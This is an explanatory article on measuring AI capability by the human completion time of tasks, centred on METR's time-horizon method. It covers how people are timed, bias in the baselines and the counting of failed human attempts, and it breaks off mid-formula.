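# Human Completion Time as a Difficulty Scale for AI Tasks, and the Problem of Tasks No Human Has Completed

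## What it means to measure an AI task in human hours

Researchers who test artificial intelligence often measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. They then rate an AI system by the length of task it completes at a fixed success rate, usually 50%. The best-known such scale comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the New York Times compared METR's chart to Moore's law, and that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development.

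The human time of a task is evaluators' measurement or estimate of how long a skilled person needs to complete it. The time horizon of an AI system is the human time of tasks that evaluators predict the system will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

### Why test scores were not enough

Researchers usually measure AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they count a system's successes. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), a METR researcher describes how systems usually do poorly on a new benchmark, then improve until scores reach 100%, or whatever lower ceiling the errors in the test allow. At that point the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best systems solve nearly all the tasks and the test no longer tells them apart. Someone then writes a harder test, but a score of 30% on the new one has no fixed relation to a score of 95%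 on the old. The Second Thoughts commentary *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves nothing on which to draw a long-term trend line.

Test results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, show how serious the difficulty is. On a set of very short tasks, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 succeeded 40% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025 succeeded every time. But GPT-4, from 2023, already scored 98%, so the set could hardly separate it from Claude. On a set of longer software tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58%, while GPT-3, a much stronger system than GPT-2, scored zero. Neither set could have measured progress over the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

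Kwa and colleagues pooled such sets into one task suite (the set of tasks on which evaluators test both people and AI systems) and ordered the tasks by human time. The suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which took people from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four files named "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". One of the longest, at eight hours, is to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies on past data so that it runs on a graphics processor, ideally thirty times as fast, without losing any functionality. For most tasks, the times came from human baselines, which are timed attempts by people (called baseliners) under conditions like those given to the AI.

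Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each AI system's success rate as tasks grew longer, and used it to find the system's horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. This put systems ranging from GPT-2, at two seconds, to OpenAI's o3 from 2025, at 110 minutes, on one scale. The horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A larger task suite, which METR (2026) introduced the following January, left the long-run doubling time unchanged at 196 days.

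Task suites still saturate when difficulty is measured in human hours. Since May 2026, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) had already reported that results were becoming more sensitive to the analysis as the suite approached saturation. Fixing one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, and those of early systems by less. Longer jobs can always be found, but few have a trustworthy human completion time.

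### Forerunners, and the statistics underneath

The idea of measuring AI against human completion time is older than METR's data. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) proposed replacing the single threshold of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with "t-AGI", a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in images, a one-hour AGI would have to sit exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI would have to found a start-up or write a new operating system. Kwa and colleagues cite this proposal and similar earlier ideas from Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, and they took from Ngo the one-month mark towards which they extrapolated their trend. Their one-hour horizon requires a system to pass about half the one-hour tasks in a particular suite, which is much less demanding than Ngo's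 standard for a one-hour AGI.

The statistical side comes from item-response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, based on who solved which questions. They infer that a student is able if the student solves questions that most others miss, and that a question is hard if only able students solve it. They do this by finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed passes and failures most probable. In the simplest version, a student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of solving it.

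Evaluators can estimate how hard a task is for AI systems from a table of which systems solve which tasks. This measure, which may be called AI difficulty, doesn't require any person to attempt the task. Its drawback, as *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) explains, is that predictions of whether a system will solve a task depend only on the gap between the system's ability and the task's difficulty. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 2.3 has no meaning outside the table.

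Kwa and colleagues removed this indeterminacy by using human completion time as the measure of difficulty instead of estimating difficulty. They put time on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts as an equal step, and expressed an AI's ability in minutes and hours. Their method also measures each AI separately, whereas in ordinary item-response theory an AI's score can shift depending on which other AIs are included.

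Nguyen and Fithian consider this anchoring of ability to an outside scale the key idea of METR's chart, and they cite the Lexile Framework for reading as an earlier example. Lexile scores a text by the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. It scores readers on the same scale, so that a reader at 1000 should understand about three quarters of a text at 1000. The parallel is close, but Lexile's formula can rate a book that nobody has read. There is no such formula for human time, so somebody has to do the task or guess how long it would take, and this difference matters a good deal for very hard tasks.

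### Four assumptions in one number

To say that an AI has a horizon of two hours is to rely on four things at once:

1. Every task in the suite has a human time: somebody could finish it in some finite amount of work.
2. The evaluators know that time, at least roughly.
3. The time belongs to a stated population of people.
4. AI systems succeed less often as human time rises.

These can fail separately, and the remedies differ.

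A task that no person can do has no human completion time. Kwa and colleagues excluded such tasks by confirming that a person had completed every task in the suite at least once, though this was often a staff member working under looser conditions, whose attempt did not count as a baseline. A task that someone could finish but nobody has yet does have a human time, and researchers might find it with enough money and patience.

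Human time need not climb steadily as tasks approach the limit of what people can do, so the scale may give no warning of that limit. Filan raised the underlying worry in the interview: people who know how to solve a simple differential equation may take about as long to do so as people who can multiply two-digit numbers take to do a multiplication, yet the equation seems harder. David Rein, the METR researcher, replied that leaving expertise out was deliberate. Many benchmarks already test increasingly rare knowledge, and systems that could solve olympiad mathematics still had trouble with errands not much harder than booking a flight. Length was meant to capture something closer to the number of actions a task requires, a notion Rein admitted was "mushy". That is a fair reason for the choice, but the choice has a drawback. If only one living specialist can solve a problem, and needs an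 afternoon to do it, the problem counts as an afternoon's task. Without that specialist, it would have no place on the scale, rather than counting as a very long task.

When few people have been timed on a task, it still has a human completion time, but evaluators know it only roughly. Of 169 tasks in the 2025 analysis, 148 had human baselines and 21 had only researchers' estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that in the larger suite of 228 tasks, 29% have an expert's estimate because METR could not obtain a valid measurement. Most of the tasks without measurements are long. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) conceded that a consistent error in the lengths of these tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. METR also argued that because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, even an error that grows with length would barely change the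 long-run doubling time. This seems right for the trend since 2019, but it is less reassuring about the newest systems, whose horizons depend on the tasks that the fewest people have timed.

Human completion times describe a population only if the people timed are representative of it. METR times professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average because it thinks, as Ngo does, that laypeople have too little practice at most tasks for their times to mean much. But professionals' times also vary with how well they know the context. Kwa and colleagues gave some real issues from one of their own code repositories to both the code's maintainers and outside contractors. One issue, a crash caused by a missing folder, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81, and both fixed it correctly. Across the issues they could compare, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The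 AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A time horizon quoted without saying whose times it uses could therefore be off by a factor of ten even if nobody made a mistake.

Nguyen and Fithian's definition formally requires an AI's success rate to fall as human time rises. Otherwise, an AI whose success rate fell below one half at 20 minutes, rose above it at an hour and later fell below it again would have three 50% horizons. METR's software tasks broadly satisfy this condition when averaged over many tasks, but it can fail elsewhere. On a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between an AI's success and a job's price, which should track the hours of work involved. METR reported in January 2026 that the reason was still unknown.

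### Three common misreadings

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, though people often take them to mean how long the AI can work alone. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. An agent might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, while running all night without finishing anything would not raise its horizon.

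A two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do all work that takes people two hours. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average, and results vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon may not apply outside the task suite. When METR repeated the method in other fields, horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The suite's tasks also come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and they suit someone with no background knowledge of the project. An established employee's day of work seldom looks like that, which is one reason METR denies that an eight-hour horizon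 would let AI automate all jobs.

The last misreading is to add up the times of separate tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The same applies to searching ten million words for a few specific details. A thousand people, or a thousand copies of an AI, could divide such work and finish it quickly. METR uses "task" to mean a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

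This rule affects how far the scale can reach. Ngo thought that projects that take people much longer than a year, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, can almost always be broken into subtasks that do not require the whole context. If those subtasks are independent enough, METR's rule would count them separately, and there would be few tasks at the long end of the scale, even if the projects took many years.

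## Timing people on the tasks

Evaluators first have to decide whose time should count. David Rein told Filan on the AXRP podcast that METR looks for people who might plausibly do the task as part of their job.

Other evaluators have chosen other populations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test made up of game-like environments, recorded 486 members of the public, chosen without regard to training or skill. Their median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in designing AI experiments, recruited 24 people with direct research experience, from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. An hour of work by a member of the public is not the same unit of difficulty as an hour of work by a specialist.

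### How METR makes a baseline

The largest part of METR's suite is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. METR contracts professionals in these fields and matches them to tasks by hand. The matching can go wrong, and Rein gives the example of someone who has the right general background but has never used the one tool that matters for the task.

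Baseliners work in the same software environment as the AI agents and generally get the same instructions and tools. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and some tasks come with code, data or documentation. HCAST baseliners are not allowed to use AI tools. METR records their screens and audio so that reviewers can catch cheating, and it throws out attempts that broke the rules.

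A program scores the result from 0 to 1. Many tasks allow only a 0 or a 1. For the rest, METR sets a target score. The baseliner tries to reach it as quickly as possible, and an AI agent must also reach it to pass.

METR pays for up to eight hours on a task, and baseliners may give up earlier. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) describes eight hours as the effective cut-off for most attempts. But HCAST contains tasks rated at up to 30 hours. After METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, 31 tasks had human times of eight hours or more, but METR had measured only five of those times.

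Money is the main obstacle to longer attempts. In a May 2025 reply to abstractapplic, Thomas Kwa of METR said baselining had cost over $150,000 so far. The people in the 2025 analysis logged 2,529 hours. If four people each did the same task, and it took a working month of 167 hours, they would log 668 hours, more than a quarter of that total.

### Paying people to be quick

Baseliners earn an hourly rate plus bonuses. According to Witkin's critique in Transformer, *Against the METR graph*, the bonus for success was half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest baseliner earned a further bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

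Witkin objects that people who are paid by the hour earn more by working slowly, and that the speed bonus was too uncertain to offset this. Suppose the rate is $100 an hour and attempts average four hours. Success then brings a $200 bonus, and being fastest brings another $400. Taking an extra hour earns $100, so it loses money only if it lowers the baseliner's chance of being fastest by more than about 25 percentage points (ignoring its small effect on the average). Someone in a close race therefore has a financial reason to hurry, but Witkin's objection holds for someone who has no hope of being fastest.

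Kwa and colleagues also report that their payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early so that they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Hourly pay may have lengthened some successful attempts, while the bonuses led people who would have succeeded slowly to quit. Losing those slow successes makes tasks look shorter, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

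*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office work, handles the trade-off between speed and quality differently. An expert reviews each finished piece of work, and if it falls short, the worker has to revise it and the extra time is added to the total. Two people do each task. If the slower takes more than 1.3 times as long as the faster, the researchers time a third person.

### Combining several times into one

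According to Nguyen and Fithian, a METR task typically has about four human attempts. METR excludes the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of three times, for example, is the cube root of their product.

Suppose three baseliners finish a task in 20, 40 and 270 minutes. The arithmetic mean is 110 minutes, which is far from anyone's time and depends mostly on the slowest person. The geometric mean is the cube root of 20 × 40 × 270, or 60 minutes. If the slowest person had taken 540 minutes, the arithmetic mean would have risen to 200 minutes, but the geometric mean only to 76.

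One reason for using the geometric mean is that it reduces the effect of outliers. Another is that completion times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so people take twice the typical time about as often as they take half of it. The geometric mean is the ordinary average of those logarithms, converted back into minutes, so it suits a method that relates AI success to the logarithm of human time. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicted AI performance better than the arithmetic mean did.

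In a January 2026 note, METR estimated that arithmetic means would have been about 25% higher. An employer budgeting for a hundred such jobs would want the arithmetic mean, since the slow attempts also cost money. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for AI systems that answer without writing out their reasoning, uses the arithmetic mean of the correct attempts, so its times would differ from METR's even if the same people had done the same tasks.

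Three or four timings per task are too few to identify outliers. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) timed at least three computer science graduates on most tasks and discarded any time more than two standard deviations from the task's mean. In a group of fewer than six numbers, none can lie that far from the mean, so the rule never removes anything from a task with three timings.

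The same researchers report close agreement between their annotators, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha compares how much annotators differ on the same task with how much the tasks differ from each other. If a set mixes very short and very long tasks, alpha can be high even when annotators disagree a good deal about each one.

### Three collections and three kinds of clock

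METR's 2025 suite combined HCAST with two other collections. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, such as repairing a language model with scrambled internal word representations. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of single steps from a programmer's day, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password.

| Collection | Tasks in 2025 | Human times | People timed | Their goal |
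|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Contracted professionals | Reach a target score quickly |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Same pool of contractors | Get the best score possible in 8 hours |
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR staff | Answer one question |

Witkin quotes totals of 140 people and 563 attempts for all of HCAST, but only part of HCAST went into the 2025 suite. For that suite, Kwa and colleagues count 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench together, 286 of them successful. In their appendix, they attribute the same 286 successes to HCAST alone, out of about 460 attempts. By either count, each task with a measured time had between three and four successes on average. SWAA adds 249 attempts, 236 of them successful.

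The eight hours given for a RE-Bench task are a time budget, not a finishing time. METR told baseliners to do as well as they could within it, then averaged the scores of those who had worked for between seven and nine hours. An AI agent passes if it reaches that average. This avoids the problem of people who never finish, because everyone who works for the full period gets a score. However, the eight hours are then a measure of how long people worked, and the difficulty of the task depends on how skilled they were.

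METR timed staff members on SWAA with a purpose-built web page, because its usual software adds anywhere from a few seconds to tens of seconds to an attempt, which is too imprecise for a task that takes two seconds. The clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. METR timed each multiple-choice question four times, allowing one answer per attempt, and each fill-in question three times, allowing repeated tries. It had written 71 questions without looking at how AI systems did on them, and it dropped five that more than one person got wrong.

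Times below about one minute come from METR employees who have already read the instructions, while longer times come from contractors who read them while the clock runs. METR considers errors in the shortest times harmless, since it hardly matters to the long-run trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. That is reasonable for a trend that covers so many doublings, but it is a poor reason to trust a comparison between a 30-second task and a two-minute one.

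### Skill, context and AI help

Besides having about five years of experience, most of METR's baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues think they are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. Skilled people finish faster because they recognise the kind of problem, pick a suitable tool and waste less effort on approaches that fail. METR adds that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

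Missing context has the opposite effect. Context here means knowledge that an experienced employee has but that is neither in the task description nor familiar to most outside experts, such as where things are in the code, which faults have occurred before, and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A newcomer has to work this out during the task, and the time this takes is counted. When METR gave contractors real issues from its own code, some had to find out what the project's data-management tool was before they could start.

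METR designed its suite to need little context, but when Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts, they found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took between 25% and 75% of the time, so a task rated at ten minutes might contain only five minutes of work.

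METR concludes on its results page that its human times are probably longer than an expert would need for equivalent work in their everyday job. It recommends treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. This makes the comparison between people and AI fair, because the AI agent also starts without context.

For *TasteVal*, researchers paid each expert to fill in missing background before the test by spending 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review. The experts had only a broad description of the problem at that stage. The researchers then compared the best human attempt on each task with the AI's, under equal limits on time and computing power. Because they were comparing the quality of results, they didn't have to decide whether the reading was part of the task. A scale of human time would require that decision, since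 sixteen hours of reading followed by four hours of work could count as a four-hour task or a twenty-hour one.

The rules on AI help differ just as much. METR barred it for HCAST and allowed it for RE-Bench. *TasteVal* gave all its experts the same AI agent to write their code, but they had to design and interpret their experiments without AI. When a task has a target score, AI help makes people finish sooner. As *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out, that would give an AI system of the same ability a shorter horizon. RE-Bench fixes the time, so AI help raises the score people reach, and therefore the score an AI agent needs to pass. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that RE-Bench's human scores may be too high for this reason.

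Neither allowing nor forbidding AI help is a neutral choice when timing people. Times that include AI help would shrink as the tools improve, so a task's length would depend on the year somebody timed it. Forbidding it means timing a way of working that fewer and fewer programmers use.

### When a biased sample changes the trend

Witkin's main argument is that METR timed only around three people per task, all from its own circle, and so can't generalise to software engineers, let alone to humans in general. He adds that the baseliners' lack of context almost certainly inflated the times, possibly by a lot. METR did not comment before the piece appeared, but on its results page it agrees with him about the direction of the error, though not about how much it matters.

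Witkin's complaint combines two problems. The first is that a small sample makes each task's time noisy, though much of this noise averages out over a large suite if it is independent from task to task. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of such noise by multiplying every task's length by a random factor drawn from the spread they had seen between real baseliners, and the projected date of a one-month horizon changed little. The second problem is that people from one social circle may share a bias, which adding more tasks would not remove. Witkin is right that METR's published error margins leave out both problems, because METR calculates them by resampling tasks and AI runs while holding the human times fixed.

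A bias that changes every recorded time by the same factor affects the estimated horizons but not their doubling time. Suppose that METR's baseliners are exactly twice as fast as the population it cares about. METR would record tasks that take that population one, two and four hours as taking 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. If AI systems reached those three levels at intervals of seven months, each horizon METR reported would be half what it should be, but the doubling time would still be seven months.

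In symbols, let *T* be the time the target population would take and *R* the time METR records. Suppose that

*R* = *c* × *T*^*k*

where *c* is a constant bias and *k* describes a bias that changes with length. Taking logarithms gives log *R* = log *c* + *k* × log *T*. The constant *c* moves the whole trend line up or down without tilting it. If *k* is 1, the doubling time is correct. If *k* is greater than 1, METR overstates long tasks more than short ones, and the true doubling time is *k* times the reported one.

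A constant bias therefore has little effect on forecasts. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and assumes that horizons double every 218 days. AI systems would then reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving every horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

The effect of a length-dependent bias on the trend depends on the range of horizons the trend covers. The horizon doubled about 13.2 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Claude Opus 4.5, which METR estimated at 320 minutes in January 2026. It doubled only 6.5 times between the first version of GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes on the enlarged suite, and Opus 4.5. If METR overstated the longer end of either range by a factor of two relative to the shorter end, one of those doublings would not be real. The table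 applies this calculation to METR's reported doubling times, assuming that the bias grows evenly with each doubling of length.

| Error at the long end relative to the short end | Doubling time since 2019 | Doubling time since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None (as METR reported) | 196 days | 131 days |
| Long tasks overstated by a factor of 2 | 212 days | 155 days |
| Long tasks overstated by a factor of 10 | 262 days | 267 days |
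| Long tasks understated by a factor of 2 | 182 days | 114 days |

Only the largest of these errors would substantially change the long-run trend. The recent trend is much more sensitive to them. A tenfold error would roughly double its doubling time and eliminate the apparent speed-up since 2023.

Witkin thinks the error probably runs in that direction, because short tasks can't get much shorter, whereas engineers with the right expertise might finish long ones much faster. He offers METR's trial on its own code as evidence that baselines are inflated, but the individual results don't support the pattern he expects. On three issues that took the code's maintainers five minutes each, contractors took 69, 81 and 93 minutes, roughly 14 to 19 times as long. On an issue that took a maintainer 20 minutes, a contractor took 113, less than six times as long, although that solution still needed changes.

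In each of the four cases, the contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning an unfamiliar project than a delay that grows in proportion to the task's length. A fixed delay inflates short tasks the most, since five extra minutes would double a five-minute task but barely change a four-hour one. Removing this extra time would lower the horizons of older systems more than those of newer ones, so true progress would be faster than METR reports. Four issues are far too few to settle the matter, and none took the maintainers more than 20 minutes, but they do show that missing context need not bias the trend in the direction Witkin expects.

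METR's own confidence roughly matches this arithmetic. Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher who also replied to abstractapplic, said the team was most confident that some exponential trend existed on its tasks, less confident in the exact doubling time, and least confident in the individual horizons. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) supports that ranking but could not test whether METR had assigned its strongest baseliners to its hardest tasks.

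### What evaluators should report

Readers can judge such biases only if evaluators publish the details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, lists what a report should contain when it compares AI with people:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them
- statistics on how the participants performed
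- the conditions of the human test, including the resources participants could use
- any differences between the human test and the AI test

If evaluators have no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another point of reference, such as expert judgement.

A study can't always report how many people it timed. *Think Fast* recruited through its researchers' professional networks, as METR did according to Witkin, and collected 733 attempts, of which 495 were correct. It reports 31 records of participation but not the number of people, because its two sets of records shared no identifier. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a typical time reflects the abilities of thirty people or only a few.

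Evaluators who build a scale from completion times should also state the pay and bonuses, when people had to stop or could give up, and whether the clock ran while they read the instructions. They should publish each person's time on each task under an anonymous label. If the same people attempted both short and long tasks, other researchers could then check whether the faster workers had mostly received the longer tasks, a bias that would change the slope of the trend.

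## Accounting for people who fail or give up

METR leaves baseliners' failed attempts out of a task's human time, so the figure measures only how long the task takes people who complete it. An employer might instead want to know how long a typical baseliner would need. Some of the people who stopped would have finished later, and others never would have.

The two answers differ more on harder tasks. Nearly every baseliner finishes an easy task, so its human time reflects the whole pool, but perhaps only the strongest finish a hard task, so its human time reflects only them. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore describes METR's task lengths as averages over its top baseliners. If an average baseliner would need four hours for a task rated at two, an AI system that completes it gets credit for only two.

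### How often baseliners failed

In METR's 2025 suite, people succeeded in 95% of attempts at the very short SWAA tasks, but only 51% of attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench. On the longer tasks, the success rate was often below 50%. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% time horizon for the human baseliners, using the same method as for AI systems, and got about 1.5 hours. One might have expected about eight hours, because METR had paid the baseliners for up to eight hours per task.

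Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5 hours artificially low. They left failures out of their task lengths for two reasons. First, METR would have to pay for many more attempts per task to work out how the chance of success rises with time spent. Second, many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to an AI system. Some lacked the expertise for their task. Others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted, and the pay scheme rewarded people for moving on quickly. In its January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR repeated the second reason and accepted that counting failed attempts would increase its task lengths.

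Some human failures have causes that would also affect an AI, such as a task that requires guesswork. Kwa and colleagues say their method underestimates AI performance in such cases. People fail most on long tasks, so the researchers trust the ratings of those tasks least and suspect they are too low. If so, AI may be improving faster than METR reports.

### Counting unfinished attempts

If a person gives up on a task after six hours, we know only that they would have needed more than six hours to finish it. Statisticians call this a censored time. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they use survival analysis to combine censored and complete times.

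Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, in 2 and 4.5 hours, and two give up, after 6 and 8 hours. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, which is the square root of 2 × 4.5, or 3 hours. Three of the four people worked longer than that, including both who gave up.

The simplest survival model assumes that people finish at a constant rate *r*, so that someone who has worked for six hours is as likely to finish in the next few minutes as someone who has just started. The chance of still being at work after *t* hours is then *e*^(−*rt*), and the probability density for finishing at exactly *t* hours is *r* × *e*^(−*rt*). Multiplying the terms for all four people gives

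*r* *e*^(−2*r*) × *r* *e*^(−4.5*r*) × *e*^(−6*r*) × *e*^(−8*r*) = *r*² *e*^(−20.5*r*)

The rate that makes these four results most probable is 2/20.5 per hour, the number of successes divided by the total hours worked. The mean completion time is the inverse, 20.5/2 = 10.25 hours. When people finish at a constant rate, the geometric mean is about 0.56 times the ordinary mean. Here it is about 5.8 hours, nearly twice METR's figure.

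The 10.25 hours figure can also be interpreted without the model. An employer who paid all four people would have bought 20.5 hours of work and received two finished tasks, or 10.25 hours of work per finished task.

METR's completion times are roughly log-normal, so a log-normal model is an alternative to assuming a constant rate. Fitted to only the two successes, this model has a geometric mean of exactly 3 hours. Adding the two censored times raises it to about 6.5 hours. In this example, counting the failures changes the estimate much more than the choice between the two models does.

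Survival analysis can also handle some of the failures that METR considers irrelevant. If the two people had each lost interest after 15 minutes, the total would be 7 hours and the mean 3.5 hours, only slightly above the finishers' average of 3.25 hours. A short unfinished attempt changes the estimate little because it contains little information. Boredom and interruptions do not bias the estimate as long as they are unrelated to how well the work is going, because the people who leave are then typical of those who stay.

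The method is less accurate when people leave because they are stuck. Those who quit after six hours for this reason were probably further from finishing than others who had worked as long, so the model underestimates the true completion time. METR's pay scheme encouraged people to quit when stuck, since baseliners who were making no progress had the most to gain by switching tasks.

Wrong answers are also hard to account for. Someone who submits a faulty program after an hour believes that the work is complete. Treating this as a censored time of one hour assumes that they would have carried on and eventually succeeded if they had known about the fault. OmegaUse-OfficeVal avoids that assumption by requiring people to revise inadequate work while still being timed.

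### People who would never finish

If the completion rate is constant and above zero, everyone finishes eventually. That is hard to believe of a programmer who has never encountered the mathematics a task requires, and who might have no better chance of finishing after a hundred hours than at the start.

A task's difficulty for people therefore has two parts, the share of them who can do it at all and the time those people need. If *s* is the share who can do the task, and they finish at a constant rate *r*, the proportion still working after *t* hours is

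(1 − *s*) + *s* × *e*^(−*rt*)

The first term never shrinks, however long the evaluators wait. In the four-person example, two explanations fit the results almost equally well. Either everyone can do the task and needs 10.25 hours on average, or 40% of people could never do it and the other 60% need 5 hours on average. The results are only 8% less probable under the second explanation.

Telling the two accounts apart would take many more attempts of the same length. Under the first account, 46% of people would still be working after eight hours, compared with 52% under the second. After 20 hours, the figures would be 14% and 41%. To distinguish inability from slowness, evaluators therefore need some people to keep working long after most would give up.

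Two tasks can get the same time rating even when far fewer people can complete one of them. Suppose that nine in ten engineers can fix one bug and only one in ten can fix another, and that those who succeed take about three hours in both cases. METR's method rates both as three-hour tasks. A constant-rate model would rate the second as much longer, which separates the two but treats a lack of expertise as a need for more time. Giving ordinary engineers a week to work on the second bug would not produce many more fixes.

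The share of people who can do a task also depends on whom the evaluators recruit. A task that one in ten general programmers can do might be routine for specialists in the right tool, so a failure by someone with the wrong expertise reflects the recruitment more than the task. METR is right not to count such a failure as eight hours of ordinary difficulty. But discarding it without publishing the success rate leaves out too much, because readers then can't tell a three-hour task that everyone finishes from one that most people fail.

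### How much counting failures changes the horizons

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, published in November 2026, is the most direct test of these problems. METR's analysis treats human times as exact. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty from failed attempts, small samples and guessed times through to the horizons and doubling times, and repeated the analysis under several assumptions.

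Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase of that size would raise Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to between 410 and 470 minutes. This is much smaller than the near-doubling in the four-person example, where half the people failed, and only after long attempts. In METR's suite, people rarely failed the shortest tasks, and some of those who failed longer ones gave up quickly.

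Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, partly because independent errors tend to cancel out. The intervals were already wide. For example, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, on its older suite, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

A shared bias distorts the horizons more. ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people, and it moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 320-minute horizon could then be anywhere from about 2 hours 20 minutes to more than 12 hours. So the choice of baseliners could matter more than the treatment of failures.

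Although failures are concentrated among the long tasks, counting them changed the doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Suppose that counting failures raised the newest system's horizon by 47% and left the oldest system's unchanged. That would add a little over half a doubling to the growth between them. The trend from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 spans 13.2 doublings, so its doubling time would fall by 4%, from 196 days to 188. The trend since GPT-4 spans 6.5 doublings, so its doubling time would fall by 8%, from 131 days to 121. Both changes are in line with what ErnestScribbler found, and they imply faster progress, as Kwa and colleagues suspected.

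Stronger baseliners may have been assigned to harder tasks, and this bias might change the doubling time more. Survival analysis can't detect it, because a strong person's three-hour success looks the same in the data as an ordinary person's. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

### Comparing AI with people who also fail

METR's time horizon counts an AI's failed attempts in its success rate but excludes people's failed attempts from the human completion times. The 50% success threshold also has no particular connection to human performance, since METR's baseliners succeeded less than half the time on tasks longer than about an hour and a half.

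*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead proposes a human-relative horizon, the task length at which an AI's success rate falls below that of the human baseliners. The post argues for this measure on the grounds that nobody knows whether people could complete half of the month-long tasks that would extend METR's series. If they couldn't, an AI wouldn't need to complete half of them to match human performance.

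Both curves have the same form. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the curves assume that

log(odds of success) = *a* − *b* × log₂(task length in minutes)

Here *a* describes performance on one-minute tasks, and *b* is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. The curves cross at a length *H*, where

log₂ *H* = (*a* for the AI − *a* for people) / (*b* for the AI − *b* for people)

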